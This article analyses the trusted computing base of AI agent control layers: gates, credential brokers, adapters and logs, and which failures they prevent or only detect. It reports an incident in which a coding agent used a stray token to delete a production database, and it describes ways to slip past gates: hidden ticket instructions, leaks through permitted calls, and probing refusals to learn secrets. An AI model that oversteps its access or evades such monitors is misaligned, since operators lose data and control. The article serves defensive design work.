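# The trusted computing base of AI agent control systems: what must be trusted, and which failures evidence can only detect

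## The trusted base and the parts of a mediated agent

The trusted computing base (TCB, or trusted base) of a system is the set of all components whose failure could break a stated security property. The idea comes from military computing in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Engineers now apply it to AI agents, in which a language model reads instructions and documents, decides what to do next, and acts through tools such as a file editor, a mail service or a cloud provider's interface. In many of these systems, the model only proposes actions. A layer of ordinary software checks each proposal, holds the passwords and keys, carries out the action and records what happened.

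Analyzing the trusted base means identifying which parts of that layer have to work for a given promise to hold. It also means determining whether the layer can still stop the damage when a part fails, or people can only find the damage later, in the logs or by looking at the state of the world.

A component is trusted if its failure can break the property, and trustworthy if it will not fail. Suppose a firm keeps its cloud password in a script that nobody has read for three years. The script is trusted because everything depends on it, but nobody has grounds to call it trustworthy. Each part of the trusted base is therefore a liability, and engineers try to move parts out of it because the property survives any misbehavior by a part outside.

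People can be part of the trusted base too. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents and limits their powers, includes the human operator whenever the operator's approval releases an action. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, warns that operators under load approve every prompt that comes up. The system then relies fully on an operator whose approval is not a very reliable check.

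### The reference monitor and the Orange Book

The Air Force needed to protect its computers from insiders. Existing defences put a barrier around the computer and its users, but they did little against someone with a legitimate account who could write programs and use them to take over the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that a panel of specialists proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions in the cells.

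The panel set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing.
- It must run on every access. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

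The reason for the second requirement is central to trusted-base analysis, because an exemption from the check makes the trusted base larger. Anderson's example was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. A hardware register confined each program to its own memory, but for input and output the program called the system's supervisor, most of which ran with the register's check switched off. So the check did not run on every access. If the supervisor is counted as the monitor instead, then the monitor and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

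The panel insisted on complete analysis because it had little faith in the alternative of hiring people to attack the system and fixing what they find. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but if the attackers fail, the system's security remains unknown. The panel also acknowledged that the reference monitor concept presupposes correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. If a user is misidentified, a monitor can apply its list perfectly and still grant access to the wrong person.

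The term "trusted computing base" got its standard use from the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 evaluation criteria and one of *The Rainbow Books*. The Orange Book kept Anderson's three requirements, but many systems on the market had mechanisms too large or complex to satisfy the third. It therefore used the broader term for whatever enforces the policy, whether that is a small security kernel, a filter in front of the system or the entire system. Its test for the boundary is that designers must build the base so that protection does not depend on anything outside it. Confidence in the base falls as the code inside it grows.

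The Orange Book notes that in some systems the policy concerns objects defined only by the application, and that the application code enforcing the policy then belongs in the trusted base. This fits agents well, because an operating system's kernel manages files and processes but has no concept of a "staging volume" or a "customer email". Most of the interesting rules for an agent are therefore in application code.

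### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Between those two reports, in 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, started from the admission that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. They offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious, and described them as warnings, not absolute rules. Five of the eight need only a line each:

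- Open design: security rests on keys, and the design itself need not be secret.
- Separation of privilege: a lock with two keys beats a lock with one.
- Least privilege: each program gets only the permissions that its job needs.
- Least common mechanism: users share as little machinery as possible.
- Psychological acceptability: people can use the protection correctly as a matter of routine.

Economy of mechanism is the principle that a design should be as simple and small as possible. The security-specific argument for it is that normal users don't try improper paths to data, so they won't notice and report a bug that opens one, as they would an ordinary bug. Finding such a bug requires inspecting the mechanism line by line, which is feasible only when the mechanism is small.

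Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder are suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since then.

Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses any request that no rule allows. A mistake in such a rule usually blocks someone who should have access, and that person complains. If the rules instead list what to forbid, a mistake gives access to someone who shouldn't have it, and this may go unnoticed for a long time.

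Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed compromise recording, an idea from physical security in which a mechanism that reliably records a breach might replace a more elaborate one that prevents it. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get the papers but has to damage the cabinet, and the next legitimate user will see the damage. If the papers held a tactical plan, the army can draw up a new one, making the stolen copy worthless.

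They doubted that this carries over to computers. It is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover a breach once security has failed. A break-in to a computer usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo both the logical damage and the internal records of tampering. Modern tamper-evident logs partly address the tampering with records, but they do much less to ensure that someone discovers the breach, because even a perfect record is useless if nobody reads it. Knowing that the tactical plan was stolen is also enough to repair the loss, which is not true of many other losses. If an agent destroys the only copy of a database, finding out does not restore the data.

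### A request, followed from planner to record

For example, a small software firm might use an operations agent that is allowed to read support tickets, edit a configuration file, delete a storage volume and email customers. The firm runs a staging copy of its product for testing changes and a production copy for customers, each with its own volume. An engineer types "delete the staging volume".

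1. The planner, which is the language model, reads the request and proposes a call to the deletion tool with the argument "staging".
2. An adapter translates the proposal into a normalised action, the standard form on which the gate decides. It looks up "staging" in the firm's inventory, finds volume 17, and fills in the operation, the volume, the label and the engineer's name.
3. The gate, which is the software that allows or refuses an action before it takes effect, compares the normalised action with its rules. One rule lets the agent delete volumes labelled "staging" at an engineer's request, so the gate allows it.
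4. The credential broker holds the key to the firm's cloud account and uses it for this one action. The planner never sees the key.
5. The tool receives its instructions through the adapter, in the form that the cloud provider expects, and sends the provider a delete command.
6. The effect follows: the provider destroys volume 17.
7. The record gains an entry with the engineer's name, the normalised action, the gate's decision and the provider's reply.

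A gate is a reference monitor only if it meets Anderson's three requirements, and nothing in the list above guarantees that it does. One weak spot is the adapter, which translates once before the gate and again after it, so the provider acts on a different description of the deletion from the one the gate evaluated.

Metere takes each irreversible action through a similar path of request, decision, execution and audit. A shared identifier links the entries, so an approval with no matching execution or error is easy to spot. Metere counts an action as irreversible if the agent's runtime, the program that runs the agent, cannot restore the earlier state on its own. An edit to the configuration file is reversible if the runtime holds the change in a buffer it can roll back. Sending an email is irreversible, and so is a deletion at a provider the runtime doesn't control.

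Something close to this example happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a startup that writes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that a coding agent deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in a single call to the hosting company Railway (quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it had been working on a routine task in the staging environment. In Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine, and that Railway's interface executed the call as it would have executed a person's command. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The interface required no confirmation,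 the token worked across environments, and the backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. Railway later recovered the data.

In this case, there was no credential broker and no gate that the agent had to pass. The planner could access the token, so keeping the production database intact depended on the planner behaving correctly, which put the planner in the trusted base.

Adding a gate would not have been enough while the stray token remained. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for fast checks on agent actions, lists the routes that complete mediation must cover: retries, alternate credentials, direct calls through the provider's programming library, shell commands and background workers. It recommends that an operator try calling the destination directly with the agent's own credentials, then stop the gate and check whether anything still gets through. The direct call would have exposed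 the problem at PocketOS.

### Prevented, detect-only and silent failures

A prevented failure cannot take effect while the trusted base works. Suppose a support ticket contains a hidden instruction to delete the production volume, and the planner follows it. The gate finds no rule that allows the deletion and blocks it, so the volume survives even though the planner failed completely.

A detect-only failure can take effect but leaves evidence that lets people find it. Suppose the firm moved live customer data onto volume 17 last week and nobody updated the volume's label in the inventory. The engineer asks for the staging volume to be deleted, the gate allows it because volume 17 is still labelled "staging", and the provider destroys the live data. The failure was in the inventory, a trusted component. The record names volume 17 and the provider's list no longer includes it, so the firm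 can reconstruct what happened.

A silent failure is neither prevented nor visible in the evidence the firm collects. Suppose the planner writes an email to a customer and adds an outside address as a blind copy. The adapter includes the customer in the normalised action but omits the outside address. The gate approves a message to the customer alone, but the mail service delivers it to both addresses. The record stores only the normalised action, so it matches the approval.

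This last bug shows that a failure's class depends on the design and the evidence as well as the mistake. If the firm starts collecting the mail service's delivery log and compares it with its own record, the leak becomes detect-only. If the adapter passes the blind copy to the gate, and the gate refuses unknown addresses, the leak becomes a prevented failure.

Firms often test a new gate in what *ZeroGate* calls shadow deployment, where the gate records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. This is a good way to find missing adapters and bad rules, but during shadow deployment every failure the gate would have prevented is detect-only at best.

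Calling a failure "prevented" also assumes that the trusted base works. *Kairos* (2026) places the whole agent inside an isolated environment and assumes that it may be fully adversarial. The design guarantees that every effect leaving the environment passes a monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold whatever the agent does, provided that the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine work and the model's provider does not collude with an attacker. They also hold whatever the monitor decides, so a monitor with a badly written rule could release the deletion of the production volume without violating any of them.

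### A trusted base belongs to a property

The firm might want two guarantees from its control layer. The first is that the agent never deletes a volume outside staging. The second is that the firm can later prove which engineer ordered any given deletion.

The first promise depends on the inventory, the adapter, the gate, the broker, the deletion tool and the machines they run on. It does not depend on the record, so the production volume is no less safe if the disk that holds the log fills up. The second promise depends on the log-in system that identified the engineer, the code that ties her request to the planner's call, the record, and whatever protects the record from later editing. The second promise would still hold if every rule in the gate were wrong, which is also when the firm would need it most.

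Some promises combine prevention with record-keeping, such as a promise that no deletion takes effect without a record of who ordered it. The gate must then fail closed, which means it refuses the action when the system cannot write the record. Both the gate and the record belong in the trusted base.

The Orange Book treated enforcement and accountability as separate objectives. Accountability requires identified and authenticated users, and audit data detailed enough to trace an action to a specific person. *Right to History* (2026), an agent design, puts the event log and the component that produces proofs from it inside a trusted kernel and leaves external tools outside. That boundary seems right for a history of what the kernel received and decided, but it would be too small for the promise about volumes, because a faulty deletion tool could destroy the wrong volume while the log remained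 correct.

*CATP* (2026), a system for authorising agent actions and keeping evidence of them, pairs each security goal with its own trusted component and its own test. For complete mediation, the trusted part includes the agent's runtime, because the gate's refusals are only advisory if the runtime can ignore them.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) reports an experiment in which one of the two kinds of promise held while the other failed. The experiment tested revocation, the withdrawal of an agent's permission to act. When the withdrawal reached the gateways normally, they denied all 6,750 calls. The experiment then blocked delivery between one receiver of the withdrawal and the gateway behind it. In all 30 runs the receiver still recorded the withdrawal as accepted and durably stored, but the gateway admitted 3,360 calls. Every one of them took effect, half as new files and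 half as new database rows. The receiver's record was accurate about what the receiver had done, but it was no evidence that the gateway had stopped anything. Anyone who knew to look could have noticed that the gateway's confirmation was missing. Saltzer and Schroeder's suspicion of remembered permissions applies here almost word for word.

Published designs disagree about whether the language model belongs in the trusted base, but much of the disagreement disappears once each design states the property its base must secure. *AgentKernel* (2026) excludes the model because it counts only the components that must be trusted to constrain an agent that may behave adversarially. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) also excludes the model and requires that no trusted component rely on a language model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes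 the model's weights and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) because it defines the base as everything whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system.

The narrower boundary is more useful for the promise about volumes, because a working gate enforces that promise even if the planner is hostile. Suppose the firm also promises that its emails to customers are accurate. The gate can check the recipient and perhaps scan the text for passwords, but the accuracy of an email explaining last night's outage depends on the planner that wrote it. The planner is therefore a trusted component for that promise.

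## What a gate can prevent and what it can only observe

Computer scientists worked out which policies a monitor can and cannot enforce well before anyone connected a language model to tools. Their results apply to agents almost unchanged, because they concern what a monitor can observe and stop, whether the actions come from a model or an ordinary program.

### Policies that a halting monitor can enforce

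Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting it before a step that would break the policy. Firewalls, security kernels and reference monitors all work this way. Such a monitor has information only about the steps taken so far and the step about to happen, not about later steps or what the program would have done with different inputs.

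Call the sequence of steps that a program takes a run, and call any finite opening stretch of it a prefix. A run may go on forever. Schneider showed that a halting monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three requirements:

- It judges each run by itself. There is a test P such that the system obeys the policy exactly when P(s) is true for every run s.
- No continuation repairs a bad prefix. If P(t) is false for a finite run t, then P(ts) is false for every s that could follow. The program might stop right after t, so the monitor can't let a bad prefix pass in the hope that later steps will fix it.
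- Every bad run turns bad at some finite point. If P(s) is false, then P is already false for some prefix of s. Otherwise the monitor never has a moment at which to act.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, the technical term for a requirement that some identifiable bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property because the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation.

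One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs one bit of memory to enforce this. It starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on halts the program if the program tries to send a message. Versions of this rule appear in agent security under other names.

A halting monitor cannot enforce the rule that every customer who pays receives the service. While a customer waits, the service may still arrive, so there is no point at which the run has broken the rule and should be halted. The monitor can enforce a weaker rule, that a seller who has taken payment does nothing else before delivering, but a seller who stops working altogether also obeys that rule.

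When no monitor can enforce a policy exactly, a monitor can enforce a stricter policy instead, but it will also halt some runs that the original policy allows. In the extreme case, a monitor that forbids everything enforces every safety property but prevents the system from doing any useful work.

Most agent gates refuse one call without halting the agent. They return an error to the planner, which may then try something else. Schneider found that monitors that can notify the program as well as halt it can't enforce any additional policies, so the same limits apply to agent gates.

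### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A gate could do more than refuse. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) cites work by Ligatti and others on monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert their own. Such monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

Suppose the firm requires whoever deletes a volume to email its owner. A run that has deleted a volume but not sent the email could still send it, so a monitor that can only halt the run has no violation to stop. A gate that can suppress actions holds the deletion when the planner proposes it, and releases both actions if the planner later proposes the email. If the planner never proposes the email, the deletion never happens and the run obeys the rule. A gate that can insert actions could write and send the email itself.

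Holding calls is harder in practice because the planner often needs the reply to one call before it can choose the next. A held call has no reply, so the gate must either make the planner wait or return a provisional answer that may turn out to be false. The argument also works only if both actions succeed once the gate releases them. A mail service can accept the email a second before the cloud provider rejects the deletion, and the owner then has a notice of a deletion that did not happen. *Kairos* depends on the same power to suppress effects, since it holds every outside effect until its monitor releases it.

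### Events that the gate can see but not stop

Schneider noticed that a monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties, such as the rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A violation is finite and easy to recognise, but the monitor can't prevent it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, because halting the program also halts the count.

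Basin and colleagues built a general theory from this observation. They divide actions into those that the monitor can control and those that it can only observe. Clock ticks are observe-only. So, for most monitors, are an administrator's changes to someone's role or permissions. A policy is then enforceable only if no observe-only event can turn a compliant run into a violation:

If a run has complied at every step so far, it must still comply after any observe-only event that could come next.

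Basin and colleagues illustrate this with two rules about time. The first forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can enforce this rule by refusing the login, though it can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock. The second requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. If three ticks pass without a delivery, the rule is still intact, but a fourth tick breaks it. The monitor can't prevent that tick, so it can't enforce the rule.

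Schneider's requirements are necessary but not sufficient. Basin and colleagues give three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for enforcement by a monitor that observes and halts. First, every violating run must have a finite prefix that does not end in an observe-only event and that no continuation can make compliant. Second, a program must be able to decide whether any given finite run could be the start of a compliant one. Third, the empty run must comply.

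Engineers can sometimes use the theory to check whether a rule is enforceable before anyone builds the gate. If the rule is a finite-state automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory, software can determine whether a monitor could enforce it, though large rules can require a great deal of computation. No algorithm can do this for every rule that requires an unlimited stack of remembered steps.

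One such stack-based rule requires a system recovering from a failure to undo its steps in reverse order before it continues. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can block failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure may occur halfway through the undoing.

### Four rules for the operations agent

Suppose the software firm writes four rules for its operations agent.

A gate can enforce the rule "never delete a production volume" because a violation is a single call, which the gate receives before the provider does and can refuse. The rule it actually applies is "never delete a volume that the inventory labels as production", which is equivalent only while the labels are correct.

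The rule "answer each ticket within 24 hours" has the same form as the delivery rule. An unanswered ticket still complies after 24 hourly ticks of the clock, and the next tick breaks the rule. The gate could warn an engineer at hour 20. If it could insert actions, it could also send a stock reply at hour 23, which would satisfy the wording of the rule but probably annoy the customer. The firm could instead adopt an enforceable rule with a similar purpose, such as refusing the agent's other work while any ticket is overdue. That rule has the same form as the login rule, since the gate observes the clock and then refuses something it controls.

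A firm might require that no customer data influence its agent's outgoing mail. Suppose the agent reads some customer records and then writes to a supplier, "Please add 40 licences." Customer data influenced the email if the agent would have written something else, or nothing, had the records been different. The actual run looks the same in either case, so checking for influence requires comparing it with runs that did not happen. The policy therefore fails Schneider's requirement that each run be judged by itself. The firm can substitute the stricter rule that the agent sends no mail after reading a customer record, but then a support agent could not reply to a ticket after reading it.

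A gate can check that an agent writes to an allowed file, but it can only partly check that the content is correct. For example, a ticket asks for a longer timeout, and the agent changes the value in the configuration file from 30 seconds to 300 when it should have been 60. The gate receives the call before the write happens and could refuse it, but it has no information showing that 300 is wrong and 60 is right. It can reject invalid configuration text and values outside a plausible range, which prevents some errors. The rest are found only when someone compares the result with what the system needed.

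These cases give three conditions for preventing a failure. The event must reach the gate before it takes effect, the gate must be able to distinguish a good event from a bad one with the information it has at that moment, and it must be able to block the event. If any condition is not met, the failure can at best be detected.

| Rule | Reaches the gate in time | Gate can tell good from bad | Gate can refuse |
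|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete a production volume | Yes | Yes, if the labels are right | Yes |
| Answer tickets within 24 hours | Yes, as clock ticks | Yes | No |
| No influence of customer data on mail | Yes | No, it depends on other runs | Yes |
| Correct content in an allowed file | Yes | Only for obvious errors | Yes |

At PocketOS, the deletion met none of these conditions because it did not pass through a gate. In the volume 17 example, the call reached a gate that could have refused it, but the gate had the wrong information because the label was out of date.

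### Binding a decision to the exact action

A tool can do something different from what the gate approved, as happened with the blind-copied email. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) presents a design called CXI that tries to prevent this by tying each approval to one exact action.

CXI first examines where each part of a proposed call came from, because text that should serve only as evidence can end up determining what the agent does. A log from a failed test can properly identify the file that failed, but it should not determine which tool the agent uses, raise the number of retries or mark a change as approved. Suppose a support ticket at the software firm contains the sentence "Operations has approved the deletion of volume 17". The agent may quote that sentence in a comment, but may not use it to fill the approval field of a deletion request.

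The agent could do very little if no values from untrusted text got through, so small pieces of trusted code let some through. One of them might take a file path from a log, check that the path exists in the repository, and release it for use only in the file path field. A policy assigns every field of every tool to a class, and the gate refuses calls with fields that the policy doesn't mention.

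The binding works through a manifest, a record of the one action the gate is about to allow. The manifest contains digests, short fingerprints that change if the underlying data changes, of the action, the evidence for each protected field and the effect the tool will have. It also fixes the user the agent acts for, the versions of the policy and the adapter, and the state of the system at the time. The gate then uses up a one-time permission that matches the manifest, and the tool runs only with the resulting pass. If anything changes between approval and execution, the digests no longer match and the call fails.

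For code changes, the approved effect includes the repository, the starting commit, the file paths, and the fingerprints of each file before and after the change. Applying the same patch to a different commit is a different action and needs a new approval.

In a test with 400 coding tasks, the agent completed 231 safely. Another 73 runs failed because the gate could not parse the model's output, and 61 because no authorisation for the effect existed. In the remaining 35, the gate authorised the action and the tool carried it out, but the content was wrong and did not accomplish the task, as in the configuration-file problem. No unauthorised field, effect or call reached a tool in any of the 400 runs.

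In one set of 300 adversarial cases, the models proposed an unauthorised field value 196 times, and they still did so 67 times when the prompt spelled out the policy. Checking that a call has the right format offers no protection. In a separate set of 192 cases, a gate that checked only format let an unauthorised action through every time.

In the zero result, "unauthorised" means "against the policy", and the people who write the policy can make mistakes. An audit of the policies for 24 kinds of action initially found 18 problems, nine of them severe. The problems included natural-language text that counted as approval and payloads that nobody had marked as capable of causing effects. As with *Kairos*, the guarantee does not cover badly written rules, so *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* describes policy as trusted work.

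The single-use permission stops the gate from admitting the same action twice, but carrying out the action exactly once also depends on the provider recognising repeated requests.

### Labels that travel with data

Data labels help the gate apply the rule about customer data by giving it information that the sequence of calls alone lacks. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, applied this approach to language-model agents.

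*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) describes CaMeL as working out the order of steps and the movement of data from the user's request alone. Documents the agent retrieves later can supply values, but they can't change which steps run. Each value also carries restrictions on where it may go. FIDES labels the data the planner reads for confidentiality and for integrity, which is how far the data may steer actions. Fixed rules then determine what the agent may do with data under each label.

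Suppose the firm labels its customer records "customer" at the source. In such systems, a value computed from several sources takes on the strictest of their labels, so a summary of those records is also "customer". The gate can then enforce the rule that nothing labelled "customer" goes to an outside supplier. Unlike the original rule about influence, this one is a safety property, because each violation is a single identifiable step. It is also stricter, because the request for 40 licences would carry the label if the planner wrote it after reading the records, even if the records did not affect the number.

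Fixing an agent's plan in advance also helps, because the whole plan can be checked before anything runs. Schneider's limits apply to monitors that observe one run as it unfolds, and he left open how much more a mechanism could enforce if it could analyse the program beforehand. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this kind of analysis. The system first writes an abstract plan from the user's request, without consulting the installed apps. It then matches each step to a real app and checks every flow of information in the finished plan against the policy before running anything. It stopped every attack in two standard collections of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads, and scored above 80% on a test of ordinary tool use.

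An agent with a fixed plan is less able to respond to what it finds. "Email this file to John" is easy to plan in advance, but "Deal with the tickets in the queue" is harder because the right steps depend on what the tickets contain, and the planner isn't allowed to follow that text.

All of this depends on the user's request being honest, since the plan comes from it. It also requires that data be labeled correctly when it enters the system and that the software carrying the labels forward follow the data everywhere it goes. Attackers can also exploit tool descriptions. Li and colleagues attacked an earlier system, IsolateGPT, by planting a malicious description that manipulated its planner. They note that f-Secure, an earlier system that controls information flow, also accepts tool descriptions without verifying them.

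Labels also miss information that travels through the model's decisions. If the agent emails the supplier only when a customer is behind on payments, the email's existence reveals that a customer is behind, even if nothing in its text does. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) considers full tracking of such flows impractical because the model's reasoning is opaque.

### What a refusal gives away

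Refusing a call can reveal information. Chinaei's example is an agent that follows a hidden instruction to read the file where Linux stores password hashes. The gate denies the request with the message "permission denied". If the file were missing, the message would have been "file not found", so the agent knows that the file exists. It then sends an email saying so. The email contains no data returned by a tool, so a system that tracks only such data does not flag it.

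One such fact is worth little, but an attacker can collect many. The agent can work out what the firm protects by asking for a long list of files and noting each answer. It can also hide where the result came from, for instance by passing it through a calculator tool and emailing a number.

More sophisticated gate rules can make the leak worse. If the firm's gate refuses any outgoing email containing a real customer's account number, a hostile planner can submit drafts with invented numbers and learn from the refusals which ones are real. Halting the agent at the first refusal would largely close this channel. The common practice of returning an error and letting the planner continue leaves the channel open, although the gate can enforce the same policies either way.

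Chinaei proposes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which keeps a graph of calls, results and denials. When the gate denies a call, ARM links the denial to the next call and blocks that call because the denial may have influenced it. ARM also traces data through intermediate tools and can mark fields of the same result differently, one as trusted and another as untrusted, such as the name and the email address in a contact record.

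Chinaei tested ARM on three scripted attacks, one for each of these abilities. ARM blocked all three in under a millisecond each, while a simpler monitor that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session missed all three. Since he designed each attack around a feature that the simpler monitor lacked, the result shows little more than that the mechanism works as intended. He did not use a live model or measure how often ARM blocks harmless calls.

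That rate could be high, because agents run into refusals in ordinary work and the call that follows is usually innocent. If read literally, the published algorithm also treats the blocked follow-up as a new denial, so the call after that would be suspect too. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM can miss an attacker who waits or spreads the leak over several steps. A firm can shrink the channel more easily by returning the same error whether a file doesn't exist or the agent may not read it, but this does nothing about the account numbers.

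### Where permission for each call stops helping

Most gates in use decide one call at a time whether a given agent, acting for a given user, may perform a given operation on a given resource. Liu tested how much a firm can enforce this way, using tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. The study compares two gates that enforce the same eight requirements. One, HCP, is a central runtime that tracks tasks and data, and the other is an ordinary access-control list split between a gateway and a service.

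The main test consists of 18 scripted violations and 25 legitimate workflows. A script issues each harmful request directly, so the test measures the gate and not whether a model would have been tricked into making the request. With no execution checks, all 18 violations succeeded. A set of lighter controls, including ownership checks and an operator who approved every prompt, let 11 through. When the operator declined every prompt, three violations succeeded, but the agent completed only 14 of the 25 legitimate workflows. HCP and the access-control list each stopped all 18 violations and completed all 25 workflows.

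Liu then removed checks from HCP one at a time, in 16 separate versions. Without the check that a matching permission exists, six of the violations succeeded. Seven of the removals let no additional violation through. Separate targeted tests showed that six of those seven checks did matter in situations that the 18 cases did not cover. The seventh removal, of the audit log, reduced the evidence but did not weaken any defence.

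The scripted cases were built around known properties, so a perfect score on them is not very surprising. Liu also ran 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and banking environments, with live models. GPT-6.1 Sol saw the planted attack text in 141 of 144 sessions and never tried to follow its instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved four attacker goals without the gates, including a transfer of money and a phishing link. With the gates it achieved none, and they blocked all ten calls aimed at an attacker's goal. The outcome changed on only three tasks, too few for a statistically significant difference. A second round with 24 new tasks, three other models and an attacker who revised the text after a failure produced no attempts.

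For these live tasks, Liu derived the gates' permissions from the benchmark's own model solutions, so for each task the gate had a list of the correct writes. A real firm has no such list and would need looser permissions. Even with the list, the gates interfered with some legitimate work. In the second round, models completed 68 of 69 attack-free sessions without a gate, 60 of 68 with the access-control list and 59 of 67 with HCP.

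The last experiment, which used real third-party MCP servers in an isolated network under 132 combinations of workflow and protection, shows most clearly that checking permission for each call can't stop a leak made up of permitted calls. Suppose the operations agent may read customer records and email a supplier. If it reads a record and pastes it into an email, both calls are within its permissions. The gate checks the recipient but treats the body as an ordinary string, with no sign of where it came from. In Liu's tests, both HCP and the access-control list let the secret reach a permitted file or web address in this way, as if there had been no gate.

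Liu tried two remedies. The first, a session budget, restricts what the agent may send after it has read something sensitive. It resembles Schneider's rule against sending after reading, and like that rule it also stops messages that have nothing to do with the secret. The second gives the agent a handle, a reference to the data, instead of the data itself. The agent can ask the runtime to move the data to some destination, and the runtime checks the label first.

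| Workflow | Permission for each call | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file outside the permissions | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy a secret to a permitted file or web address | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
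| Send a secret that the agent already has as text | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret whose label is missing or wrong | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

Handles perform best here, but partly because the workflows suit them. With a handle, an agent can move a customer's log file between folders without reading it. It can't answer the customer's question about the log without reading it, and in a related test the same mechanism blocked a legitimate request to display a classified note. A handle no longer protects the text once the agent has obtained it, from that source or any other.

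The gate treats a secret without the right label like any other string, so the bottom row of the table is the same for every protection Liu tested, including ChainCaps, a published system that ran with its own default labels.

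## Which components must be trusted

To find the trusted base for a promise, an engineer can put every part of the system through the same test:

1. State the promise precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a given event breaks it.
2. List every component and key that could affect the outcome.
3. Take one item at a time and suppose that it is arbitrarily wrong while everything else works.
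4. Ask whether the promise can now fail. If it can, the item is in the trusted base for that promise.
5. Find out who or what can change each item in the base, and test those as well.

"Arbitrarily wrong" means that the component behaves as badly as its position in the system allows, whether the cause is a bug, an attacker or a careless edit. The likelihood of the failure doesn't matter at this stage.

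The second step is easy to get wrong because people tend to list what the architecture diagram shows. In *CONTINUITY*, a design for carrying security information from one agent control to the next, Zheng and Yang (2026) instead treat two actions as equivalent if they have the same effect. They point out that email, a web request, a browser, a shell command and a remote agent can all send the same data out of a company. A firm that wants to prevent leaks has to list all five routes, even if it thinks of its agent as only sending email.

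Because the test takes one component at a time, it can miss components that back each other up. If the gate and the cloud provider both refuse to delete production volumes, neither can break the promise alone, so the test puts neither in the base. Yet the promise fails if both are wrong. Zheng and Yang saw this when they switched off their prototype's checks one at a time. Without the check that an agent's authority never grows between steps, the prototype still stopped every attack, because other checks rejected the same changes. They warn against concluding that the check is unnecessary. An engineer who finds such a pair should record that the two back each other up. Otherwise a colleague may later remove one as redundant and leave the promise dependent on the other.

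### The operations agent, component by component

Suppose the software firm now lets its operations agent delete a production volume, or email an address it has never used before, if a second engineer approves. The planner has no keys and can reach outside systems only through the gate. The adapter gets the user's name from the login service and adds it to the normalised action. The gate signs each approval and writes a log entry for every action it allows. The credential broker acts only on a signed approval.

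The firm makes four promises:

- No unauthorised deletion: the agent never deletes a production volume that the firm still needs.
- No data leak: a customer's data reaches nobody outside the firm except that customer.
- Correct attribution: every log entry names the person in whose session the agent acted.
- Complete record: every deletion and every email has an accurate entry in the log.

"Yes" in the table means that the promise can fail if that component alone is wrong.

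| Component | No unauthorised deletion | No data leak | Correct attribution | Complete record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy and its author, including the inventory labels | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credential broker | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tool | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human approver | Yes | Yes | No | No |
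| Host system and log-in service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Key that signs approvals | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Key that signs log entries | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Nearly every component appears in the leak column. The planner is included because it can paste a customer record into the body of a permitted email, as in Liu's tests. The log is included because it stores copies of what the agent sent, and those copies could be sent to the wrong place. The firm could store only a digest of each email, but then an investigator couldn't read what the agent wrote.

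Attribution has the shortest column of trusted components, partly because the firm has promised so little about it. If a planner follows an instruction hidden in a support ticket and emails a supplier during Alice's session, the log correctly names Alice as the session's user, even though she never asked for the email. To prove what Alice wanted, the firm would also have to trust the planner or ask her to confirm each action.

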